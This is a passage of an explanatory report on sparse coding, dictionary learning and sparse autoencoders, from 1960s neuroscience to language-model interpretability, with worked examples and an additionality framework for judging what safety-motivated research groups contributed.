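# Sparse coding, dictionary learning and what safety-motivated interpretability groups added to them

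## What sparse dictionary learning does, and what it means to have added something to it

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that learn a set of patterns, called a dictionary, from a dataset and describe each item in the dataset as a weighted sum of a few of those patterns. The methods go back to signal processing and a 1996 model of the visual cortex. Since about 2023, they have become a common way to examine the inside of large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually do this by training a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the internal activity of the larger one.

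Many of the people who brought SAEs to language models did so out of concern about AI safety. They hoped that explaining a model's internal computations, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, would make harmful behaviour easier to detect and control. The mathematics already existed, since SAEs build directly on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Academics had also already applied sparse coding to word vectors and to a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. How much the safety groups added depends on what the method computes and on what counts as an addition.

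### Activations, neurons and sparse codes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token's state is a list of d numbers, called its activations, which we can treat as a point x in d-dimensional space. A neuron is one position in this list.

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things and no single label fits them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron, which is the obvious approach. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron for which that approach would work: its activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero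 otherwise, and manipulating it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related matters.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This has not been confirmed for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons, and add that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even without superposition. An SAE that works well is therefore only weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis that motivated it.

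With dictionary learning, researchers give up the single neuron as the unit of analysis and look for directions instead. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the columns d₁ to dₘ of the matrix D are the dictionary and the vector z is the code, most of whose entries are zero. A dictionary with more directions than the data has dimensions (m > d) is overcomplete. Finding z for a given D is sparse coding; finding D as well is dictionary learning. Classical signal processing relied on fixed, off-the-shelf dictionaries, according to the monograph *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), and the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field departed from this in 1996 by learning the dictionary from training data.

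An overcomplete dictionary leaves the code undetermined, because there are m unknowns and only d equations. Ideally one would pick the code with the fewest non-zero entries. That count, ‖z‖₀, is awkward to minimise: its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a training method that follows gradients gets no guidance from it. The standard substitute is the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is continuous and convex, as *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) explains for the Olshausen and Field model. The quantity to minimise is then

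‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − Dz‖² is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of activity. The usual procedure alternates between a coding step, which solves for z while D stays fixed, and a learning step, which adjusts D while the codes stay fixed.

Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active elements. Researchers therefore normally hold the columns of D to length one.

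### An example in two dimensions

Take a plane, so that d = 2, and a dictionary of three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Mathematicians call this arrangement the Mercedes-Benz frame because it resembles the car badge, and *Parseval frames with n+1 vectors in R^n* (2013) uses that name. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each to any code doesn't change the point that the code describes.

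Suppose the data point is x = d₂. The code (0, 1, 0) reproduces it exactly, but so does (1, 2, 1), and so does every code (t, 1+t, t) with t ≥ 0. These codes all have zero reconstruction error, but their L1 norms differ. The norm is t + (1+t) + t = 1 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, where the code has a single active element. Negative values of t also give a larger norm, which is 1 − t between −1 and 0 and larger still below −1.

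A sum-of-squares penalty, t² + (1+t)² + t², would give a different code. It is smallest at t = −1/3, where the code is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and all three elements are active. The point x alone gives no reason to prefer either code. The preference for few active elements is an assumption about how the data arose, and a researcher who uses the L1 penalty makes it before looking at any data.

The L1 penalty selects the right element but also understates its strength. With λ above zero, the full loss for x = d₂ is smallest at (0, 1 − λ/2, 0) rather than (0, 1, 0), so λ = 0.2 gives an entry of 0.9 where the true value is 1. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect and name it as a key reason for later SAE variants.

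### The sparse autoencoder

Conventional dictionary methods run a separate search for the code of every data point. Barez and colleagues note that this does not scale to modern language models. In an SAE, a small network predicts the code instead:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, with weights W_enc and biases b_enc, turns the activations x into a code z in one pass. It uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over activations from a large body of text. The number of dictionary directions is usually a whole multiple of d, the dimension of x.

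Suppose the encoder for the 120-degree dictionary uses the dictionary vectors as its weights and has zero biases. For x = d₂, the encoder computes the inner products (−1/2, 1, −1/2), and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which gives the correct code (0, 1, 0) without a search. For x = d₁ + d₂, the inner products are (1/2, 1/2, −1) and the code is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The correct elements are active, but at half the correct strength, because d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other. Training can adjust the weights and biases to reduce such errors, but one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU cannot in general match a full search.

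Researchers use the word "feature" for a learned direction together with the inputs on which it is active. Features are unlabelled at first, so a person or another language model has to inspect those inputs and propose a label. With a linear probe, the researcher instead chooses a concept first and then trains a linear classifier to detect it in the activations. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that also have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Training an SAE does not establish that effect, so researchers have to test for it separately.

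### Additionality and its forms

Economists who appraise public spending use the term "additionality" for what a programme really contributed. The UK government's *Additionality Guide* (2008) defines it as the extent to which something happens as a result of an intervention and would not have happened without it. In one of the guide's examples, employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years, a gross change of 12,000. If employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, the additional effect is 5,000 jobs. If it would have fallen to 5,000, the additional effect is 15,000 jobs. The observed change is the same in both cases, but the additional effect depends on a baseline that nobody observes. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), also from the UK government, calls this baseline "business as usual" and makes it the benchmark for every proposal.

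For research, the gross figure is the record of papers, findings and tools, and the baseline is what academic machine learning would have produced by the same date without the safety groups. Academic machine learning was growing quickly, so the closer parallel is the area with rising employment, and counting what safety groups published will overstate what they added.

The strongest claim for a group is that a result would never have come without it. A more modest claim is that the result would have come later, and that delay is the group's lead time. How much a two-year lead matters depends largely on whether others use those years. A group may also have made the work larger or better, for instance by training bigger dictionaries on bigger models or by releasing tools that others could use. These claims need different evidence, and evaluators tend to treat them separately. For example, a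 study for Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, has separate headings for scale, acceleration and scope.

Some of the effect can be negative. The British guide subtracts displacement, meaning output that an intervention produces at the expense of output elsewhere. For very large programmes it also considers crowding out, in which public spending reduces private spending. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* summarises reviews of government subsidies for company research, in which about 40 to 45 per cent of the estimates show either no additional research spending or signs of crowding out. Displacement can also occur in interpretability, since a researcher who is training SAEs is not working on some other method. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, describes a flurry of follow-up work after the AI company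 Anthropic published promising SAE results in 2023. Some of that was probably new effort and some of it diverted effort, and we can't separate the two by counting papers.

### Priority and prior art

It is tempting to settle the matter by dates of publication, but dates can mislead in both directions.

A group that published first may have beaten others by a few weeks. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that discoveries typically come in multiples, because several people reach the same point once the groundwork is there. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on citation data. They used an index that is high when later authors cite a new paper in place of its references:

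D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ counts later papers that cite only the new paper, Nⱼ those that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ those that cite only the references. Li and colleagues searched 12,564 influential papers with a high index for those that had displaced the same predecessor, and treated these as parallel discoveries. Alan Turing's 1937 paper displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper in this sense, and Alonzo Church had published his own reformulation of Gödel's theorems in 1936. Li and colleagues suggest that without Turing, the world would have used Church's framework and science would still have advanced.

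The method is indirect, because two papers that displace the same predecessor may contain different discoveries, and a citation database doesn't record discoveries that nobody made. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for the result, but it does show that parallel discovery is common enough that being first proves little by itself. Li and colleagues also allow for other kinds of contribution, since they hold that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. In the terms used above, these are effects on lead time and scale.

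*The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* (2023) observes that people who independently discover the same thing usually share the credit. Both may deserve it, even if almost nothing would have changed had either one been absent.

Prior art misleads the other way, by making the later group's contribution look too small. Merton also wrote, in a passage that *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) quotes, that a scientist will sometimes make a discovery which "unknown to him, somebody else had made years before". An earlier paper shows that the idea was available outside the later group, but not that anyone would have taken it up, expanded it and persuaded others to use it by a particular date. Independent work already under way is better evidence that others would have done this, especially if the people doing it had the computing power and the reasons to continue.

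### Who counts as safety-motivated

In this comparison, a safety-motivated group consists of researchers who took up interpretability mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI, whether they work at a company, a non-profit or a university. Academic researchers are those who came to sparse coding or interpretability through neuroscience, signal processing, machine learning or the study of language. This distinction depends on why researchers entered the field because their employers are a poor guide. The survey by Barez and colleagues alone has authors from universities, Anthropic and non-profit laboratories. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers similarly, by whether the lead authors entered through the mechanistic interpretability and AI alignment community or have close ties to the older research community in computational linguistics.

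Some cases stay mixed under any rule. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and a tool that helps engineers find faults in a product has commercial value whether or not it reduces catastrophic risk. The companies might have funded some of their SAE work without the safety argument. In universities, researchers with academic motives often receive funding intended for safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

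Some researchers were interested in the subject before they joined a safety group. Chris Olah published work on visualising the features of neural networks in 2017. In 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers, he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification. Researchers who worked on the series later moved to Anthropic. Given Olah's record, it is hard to believe he would have dropped the subject without a safety argument for it, although he might have had fewer colleagues and less computing power.

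The counterfactual should therefore remove the safety motive and the money that came with it, but leave people in the fields they were already in. This makes a large difference to the estimate. Without the safety motive, machine learning researchers would still have worked in the field and might have arrived at SAEs by another route. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe newcomers from outside machine learning who came because of arguments about existential risk, and they name the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) as a key point of entry for such people since 2021. Many of these newcomers would presumably have worked on something else.

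Saphra and Wiegreffe consider nearly the same thought experiment. They forecast that if the alignment community lost interest, many researchers might leave and some generous funding could disappear, while others would carry on. Because their forecast is about a field that already has tools and trained people, it is a less reliable guide to what would have happened in 2022, when most of the tools for applying SAEs to language models did not yet exist.

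## Sparse codes in neuroscience and signal processing, 1961 to 2006

Sparse coding came out of neuroscience and signal processing, which at first had little to do with each other. Neuroscientists wanted to explain why cells in the visual system respond to the patterns they do, and signal-processing researchers wanted compact descriptions of sounds and images. By the late 1990s both fields were minimising much the same function, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. By 2006 they also had algorithms for learning dictionaries and theorems about when a sparse code can be recovered. Concern about AI safety played no part in this work, so this report does not count any of it as a contribution of the safety-motivated groups.

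### Redundancy and natural images

Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, wanted to know what the nervous system achieves when it passes sensory messages from one group of cells to the next. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, gave most space to the hypothesis that these relays recode their input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. The term comes from information theory. If messages carry H bits on average and last T seconds, and the channel could carry C bits per second, the redundancy is

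1 − H/(CT)

which is the unused fraction of the channel's capacity. In Barlow's version the cost of a message is the number of nerve impulses it takes. An efficient code therefore uses few impulses for common messages and many only for rare ones.

Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. There are four possible inputs (neither fibre fires, A alone, B alone, both). They can be matched one-to-one with the four outputs in 24 ways. The most common input should produce no impulses and the rarest should produce two, which leaves two of the 24 codes. If both fibres fire infrequently and B almost never fires without A, then B alone is the rarest input. In either remaining code, one of the output fibres fires exactly when A and B differ. A physiologist recording from that fibre could not describe its firing in terms of A or B separately, even though the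 code depends only on how often each input occurs.

The sensory areas of the cortex contain far more cells than incoming fibres, and Barlow pointed out that a larger channel can carry the same information with fewer impulses. For instance, ten fibres can distinguish 1,024 equally likely messages using an average of five impulses per message, while 1,024 fibres need only one impulse per message. Barlow speculated that a very few active cells, perhaps only one, might represent everything an animal perceives at a given moment. He discusses no experimental evidence in the essay, and in its summary he describes the speculations as entertainment.

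How well a code works depends on the images it has to describe. Field (1987) showed this in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* with two artificial pictures. The first consisted of dots scattered over 1 per cent of the pixels. A pixel-by-pixel description needs only 1 per cent of its coefficients for this, whereas a Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of sine waves, needs almost all of its coefficients. The second picture was a sum of ten sine waves, for which the Fourier transform needs ten coefficients out of 65,536 and the pixel description needs a high proportion.

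Natural images lie somewhere between these extremes. Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in them, and described each image with arrays of Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a short wave that fades out towards its edges, and is a common model of the "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex. Field kept the number of functions constant and varied their bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies to which each one responds. With bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, the few most active functions captured the largest share of the image's energy. The tuning of simple cells is well suited to a code that concentrates energy in a few functions this way, though the sample was small and Field did not claim to have proved the link.

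Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted sparse distributed coding with compact coding. A compact code, which is related to principal component analysis (PCA), describes the input with fewer units than the input has dimensions. A sparse distributed code does not reduce the number of units, but each unit is active for only a small share of the images. One can recognise such a code by the high kurtosis of the units' responses, a statistic that is large when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. In 55 natural scenes, Field found that kurtosis peaked when the units' bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

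### Learning the dictionary from photographs

Field had chosen the Gabor functions in advance and adjusted only their bandwidth. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, let an algorithm find the patterns itself. In the notation of the previous section, with x as a patch of an image and z as its code, the quantity they minimised is

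E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that penalises activity. They tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) for S(u) and obtained similar results. The first choice gives the L1 loss that SAEs later used. All three favour codes that concentrate activity in a few entries. With log(1 + u²) and σ = 1, for example, the code (1, 0) costs 0.69, while the code (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, costs 0.81.

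The algorithm alternates between codes and dictionary. For each patch, the dictionary stays fixed and every entry of the code changes according to

dzᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(zᵢ/σ)

until it settles. The term dᵢ·x measures how well pattern i matches the patch. The sum subtracts whatever the active patterns already account for, in proportion to their overlap with pattern i, and the last term pushes the entry towards zero. In the simulations, Olshausen and Field found the minimum with a faster numerical method and stopped when E changed by less than 1 per cent.

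After every 100 patches, the dictionary changes by

Δdᵢ = η⟨zᵢ(x − x̂)⟩

where x̂ is the reconstruction, η is the learning rate and the brackets denote an average over the patches. Each active pattern moves towards the part of the image that the reconstruction missed. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the length of each pattern to keep the variance of its coefficient constant. This serves the same purpose as holding the columns of D to length one.

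Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, including overlapping Gabor functions, and it recovered the components. They then used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Field had shown that low spatial frequencies have much more power than high ones in such images. The low frequencies would have dominated the squared error, so Olshausen and Field filtered the photographs to even out the spectrum. They also removed the highest frequencies. They cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and trained 192 patterns from random starting values. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

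Most of the learned patterns were small bars or edges at a particular position, orientation and scale, and physiologists describe the receptive fields of simple cells the same way. The patterns had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 in simple cells. PCA does not produce similar patterns. Its components extend over the whole patch and look the same for noise with the spectrum of a natural image, which shows that they don't depend on lines and edges.

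Olshausen and Field reported that training raised the kurtosis of the code from 7.0 for a random dictionary to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. The sparsity penalty alone had made the random dictionary's codes fairly sparse, so a sparse code is not by itself evidence that a dictionary reflects structure in the data. The learned dictionary's resemblance to simple cells was stronger evidence, because nobody had built it into the algorithm.

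The 1996 result also looks like one of Merton's multiples, discoveries that several researchers make independently. Olshausen and Field cited eight other works on unsupervised learning and remarked that all of these algorithms seemed to have the potential to produce similar results. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski, whose earlier work was among the eight, reported edge-like filters learned from natural scenes using independent component analysis. Without Olshausen and Field, someone else would probably have reached the founding result of learned sparse coding within a few years.

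### More patterns than dimensions

The 1996 dictionary had 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, although the filtering had left the patches with fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions. The algorithm also works with overcomplete dictionaries, which Olshausen and Field studied as a possible strategy of the visual cortex in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

If the patterns in a dictionary are orthogonal, the sum in the coding equation contains no contributions from other patterns, so each entry depends only on how well its own pattern matches the image. In an overcomplete dictionary, the patterns must overlap. A pattern that matches the image fairly well may then have an entry of zero because another pattern matches it better, so the entries are no longer linear functions of the image. Physiologists had observed weak nonlinearities in the responses of simple cells, and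 Olshausen and Field offered this competition between patterns as a possible explanation.

The anatomy also supports overcompleteness. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) estimated that the two human optic nerves contain just over 2 million fibres and the primary visual cortex about a billion neurons. He concluded that redundancy probably increases on the way to the cortex, and that the original hypothesis's emphasis on compression had been wrong.

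Barlow's new argument for sparse codes was that they help an animal estimate how often things occur, which it must do to learn, for example, that a sight predicts food. Ten binary units can distinguish 1,000 inputs, but each unit is active for about half of them, so counts based on these units mix up different inputs. Barlow reported that in a simple model, counting 1,000 inputs reliably takes roughly 1,000 units. On this view, a good code makes hidden regularities explicit and may use more units to do so.

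The patterns in a learned dictionary also depend partly on its size, m, which the researcher chooses. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that new types of element, unlike the classical Gabor shape, appear as the dictionary approaches ten times the dimension of the data. These larger dictionaries describe images with a lower L1 norm at the same accuracy, but they improved image denoising only modestly.

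### Matching pursuit and basis pursuit

Signal-processing researchers started with the other half of the problem. They had large fixed dictionaries, such as collections of Gabor functions or wavelets, and needed a way to pick a few elements for a given signal. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit for this purpose in 1993. With dictionary vectors of length one, it works as follows:

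1. Set the residual r to x and every entry of the code to zero.
2. Compute dᵢ·r for every element and choose the element for which its absolute value is largest.
3. Add dᵢ·r to zᵢ and subtract (dᵢ·r)dᵢ from the residual.
4. Return to step 2, unless the residual is small enough or the code has reached its permitted number of elements.

Each round reduces the squared length of the residual by exactly (dᵢ·r)².

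We can try matching pursuit on the 120-degree dictionary of the previous section with x = d₁ + d₂. If negative entries are allowed, one round is enough, because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. If the code has to be non-negative, as in a standard SAE, the first round picks d₁ (d₂ ties with it) at strength 1/2. The second adds 3/4 of d₂, and the third adds another 3/8 of d₁. The strengths approach the correct values of 1 and 1 but never reach them, whereas the one-pass encoder gave 1/2 and 1/2. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that also dates from 1993, refits all the chosen strengths after each selection and finds the exact values after two rounds. Later researchers have built these steps into autoencoders for neural activations.

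A greedy choice can also lead to the wrong elements. Suppose the dictionary consists of the four coordinate directions e₁ to e₄ and the vector g = (0.62, 0.62, 0.34, 0.34), which also has length one, and let x = e₁ + e₂. The inner product of x with g is 1.24, while its inner product with e₁ or e₂ is 1, so matching pursuit starts with g. It then adds e₃ and e₄ to cancel the unwanted parts of g. It converges on a code with three elements, g, e₃ and e₄, although e₁ and e₂ would have been enough.

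Basis pursuit, which Shaobing Chen, David Donoho and Michael Saunders developed in the mid-1990s, optimises over all the elements at once. It finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that satisfy Dz = x. If each entry is written as the difference of two non-negative numbers, this becomes a linear programme, for which efficient solvers already existed. In the example, the code with e₁ and e₂ has an L1 norm of 2 and the code from matching pursuit has a norm of about 2.71, so basis pursuit finds the right pair. The drawback is that it requires a full optimisation for every signal.

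For noisy signals, Chen and his co-authors replaced the exact condition with a squared error, which gives the L1 loss of the previous section up to a constant factor. Robert Tibshirani introduced the same penalty for statistical regression in 1996 under the name "lasso". Neuroscientists, signal-processing researchers and statisticians arrived at the L1 penalty within a few years of one another, for different reasons.

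### Dictionaries learned for signals

In 2000, Michael Lewicki and Terrence Sejnowski gave the learning of overcomplete dictionaries a firmer basis in probability. Their model assumes that each data point is produced by drawing a sparse code from a prior distribution, multiplying it by the dictionary and adding noise. The best dictionary is the one that makes the observed data most probable. Calculating that probability exactly requires summing over every possible code for each data point. Olshausen and Field had used only the single best code, while Lewicki and Sejnowski approximated the full sum with a bell curve around the best code. They showed that their method generalises independent component analysis to more sources than dimensions. The prior also addresses the common complaint that an overcomplete dictionary allows many codes for one data point, because it makes some of those codes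 much more probable than others.

K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, became a standard method. Its coding step runs a pursuit algorithm, usually orthogonal matching pursuit, with a fixed maximum number of active elements. The learning step then improves the dictionary one element at a time:

- Collect the data points whose codes use element j.
- Subtract the contributions of all other elements from these points, which leaves the part that element j has to explain.
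- Find the single direction, with one strength per data point, that best fits this remainder, by means of a singular value decomposition (SVD).
- Replace element j and its strengths with the result.

K-SVD updates each dictionary element's direction together with the strengths at which data points use it, which usually speeds up learning. The "K" refers to k-means clustering, the special case in which every data point uses exactly one element at strength 1. K-SVD limits the number of active elements and needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

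### When the right code can be recovered

These methods always return some code, and between about 2001 and 2006 mathematicians worked out when it is the right one. The simplest condition depends on the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different elements of a dictionary with vectors of length one. If a signal is an exact sum of k elements and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then no other code is as sparse, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find it. With μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, which allows five active elements.

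Uniqueness has a short proof. If two different codes with k elements each gave the same signal, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k dictionary vectors that equals zero. Each of these vectors has an inner product of 1 with itself and of at most μ with each of the 2k − 1 others. If (2k − 1)μ is below 1, the overlaps are too weak for the vectors to cancel, and rearranging this inequality gives the condition above. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with g, the coherence is 0.62, so the condition covers only one active element, yet basis pursuit correctly found two.

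The condition is very strict for large dictionaries. In d dimensions, a dictionary with many more than d elements cannot have a coherence much below 1/√d. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 1/64, so even the best possible dictionary guarantees recovery of only 32 active elements.

Compressed sensing gives more generous results. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, showed in 2006 that a vector with n entries, of which only k are non-zero, can be recovered from far fewer than n measurements if each measurement is a suitable random combination of the entries. The number of measurements required is on the order of

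k·log(n/k)

For k = 50 and n = 100,000, the natural logarithm of n/k = 2,000 is about 7.6, so the number of measurements needed is about 380 times a constant that depends on the type of measurement and the reliability required. The random combinations must roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector, so that no two sparse vectors produce nearly the same measurements.

If n is the number of features and the measurements are the dimensions of a layer, the theorem explains why superposition is mathematically plausible. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for 100,000 features, as long as only about 50 are active at a time. It doesn't show that a trained network does this, or that an SAE would find the features if it did.

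The guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold for a language model's activations. They assume the dictionary is known and cover only recovery of the code. With a neural network, researchers have to learn the dictionary from the same data. That problem is not convex, so the usual method of alternating between estimating the code and updating the dictionary can settle on a poor solution. The directions in a trained network also need not be randomly arranged, or nearly orthogonal for related concepts.

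The other assumptions are exact sparsity and low noise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and found that fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The coherence condition would guarantee the recovery of 300 features only if μ were below 1/599. For a dictionary of 34 million features, that requires about 350,000 dimensions, many times more than the layers of language models have. The low count does not establish that the model's own representation is sparse, because the penalty produces some sparsity by itself, as it did with the random dictionary of 1996.

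The SAEs left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. In recovery theorems for noisy data, the possible error in the code grows in proportion to the noise, so the theorems guarantee very little at this level. The unexplained part may not be noise at all, since it could contain features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or structure that no sum of directions can express.

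### Neurons as factors and neurons as data

In Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, the data were image pixels, and each entry of the sparse code stood for the activity of one neuron in the visual cortex. The model was meant to explain why these neurons have the receptive fields they do. When researchers apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a language model, the data are the activations of the model's neurons, and the sparse factors are something other than individual neurons.

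| | Image patches, 1996 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data (x) | Brightness of 256 pixels | Activations in the middle layer |
| Dictionary (D) | 192 patterns | Up to 34 million directions |
| Code (z) | Activity of model neurons | Activity of SAE features |
| Unexplained variance | 10% | Up to 35% |

The sparse coding model of the visual cortex and the superposition account of language models use the same equations but make nearly opposite assumptions about neurons. In the sparse coding model, a single neuron is a meaningful unit, whereas under the superposition hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions shared among many neurons. Evidence that the visual cortex uses a sparse code is therefore not evidence that a language model contains sparse features in superposition.

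The 1996 result was convincing because Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with decades of recordings from real simple cells. Researchers studying language models can't make a similar comparison because nobody has an independent list of a model's features. They have to judge a learned feature by the texts that activate it and by what happens when they manipulate it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for deciding whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

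## Sparse autoencoders in machine learning, 2006 to 2014

By 2006, researchers could learn an overcomplete dictionary from data, but they still had to solve an optimisation problem to find the sparse code for each new input. Machine-learning researchers wanted to feed these codes into image classifiers, which meant coding millions of small image patches. They first made the optimisation faster and then replaced it with a trained encoder, which produced the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in nearly its present form.

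### The cost of a search for every input

In 2006, Lee, Battle and colleagues argued in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* that the amount of computation required had held sparse coding back. Part of the difficulty is that simple gradient methods handle the L1 penalty's kink at zero badly. If we knew the sign of every entry of the code, the penalty would become an ordinary sum and the best code would have an exact formula. Their "feature-sign search" therefore guesses which entries are non-zero and with what sign, solves the resulting problem exactly, and corrects the guess if it is wrong. Lee and colleagues proved that this method reaches the optimum in a finite number of steps. On a test set of 100 image patches, with a dictionary of 512 elements, it took 2.16 seconds, compared with 387.90 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

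This was still slow for image classification. In *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, Denil (2012) counted just over 40 million overlapping patches in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Each patch is a separate coding problem. At 2.16 seconds per 100 patches, coding them all takes about ten days, and trying another value of λ means starting again.

The dictionary update was a second bottleneck, because the usual methods went through the whole dataset before each update. In 2009, Julien Mairal, Francis Bach, Jean Ponce and Guillermo Sapiro published an online method that updates the dictionary after every data point or small batch. It keeps two running sums,

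A ← A + zzᵀ and B ← B + xzᵀ

and then adjusts each dictionary element in turn:

dⱼ ← dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the j-th columns of A and B, and the method shortens dⱼ if its length exceeds one. The two sums hold everything the update needs from earlier data, so the method can discard each sample after use. This made dictionary learning practical for millions of samples, although each still needed its own search for a code.

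### Encoders that predict the code

Also in 2006, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder and a dictionary together. Up to a constant factor, they minimised

‖z − W_enc x‖² + ‖x − W_dec z̄‖²

The first term is the encoder's error in predicting the code z, and the second is the reconstruction error. The vector z̄ is the code after a steep S-shaped function has pushed most of its entries close to zero. Training repeats three steps for each patch:

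1. The encoder proposes a code.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the code to reduce the sum of the two terms.
3. The encoder and decoder weights each take a small step that reduces the error for the adjusted code.

After the first few thousand patches, the second step needed only four iterations on average. After training, that step was unnecessary because a single pass through the encoder gave an accurate code. Ranzato and colleagues learned 200 patterns from 100,000 patches in less than half an hour. The encoder and decoder weights were nearly identical up to a scale factor, even though they were not constrained to match.

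Another option was to force z to equal the encoder's output, which would give an ordinary autoencoder. This failed because the S-shaped function is almost flat for most inputs, so hardly any gradient reached the encoder. A ReLU passes on the full gradient wherever a unit is active, which helps explain why researchers can train modern sparse autoencoders directly.

An autoencoder with an overcomplete code also needs some restriction, or it can reconstruct everything perfectly by copying its input. *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, 2007) states the general principle that a model should give low error to points that resemble its training data and higher error to others. Limiting the information in the code, for example by making it sparse, is a simple way to do this.

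Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, a report dated 2008, combined a trained encoder g(x) with the usual L1 loss. Up to the weights of the terms, the quantity to minimise was

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + ‖z − g(x)‖²

The trained encoder was over 100 times faster than the fastest sparse optimiser and gave better recognition accuracy. If we force z to equal g(x), the last term disappears and the remaining terms are the loss of a modern SAE.

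### One step of soft thresholding

The SAE encoder can also be derived from an older search method, iterative soft thresholding. For non-negative codes, this method minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0

where the factor of ½ only changes the scale of λ. The gradient of the first term is Dᵀ(Dz − x), so a gradient step of size η moves the code to

v = z − ηDᵀ(Dz − x)

The method then accounts for the penalty by choosing, for each entry separately, the uᵢ ≥ 0 that minimises

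½(uᵢ − vᵢ)² + ηλuᵢ

The derivative is zero at uᵢ = vᵢ − ηλ. If that value is negative, the best permitted choice is zero. One full iteration is therefore

z ← ReLU(z − ηDᵀ(Dz − x) − ηλ)

If the search starts from z = 0, the term Dz vanishes and the first iteration gives

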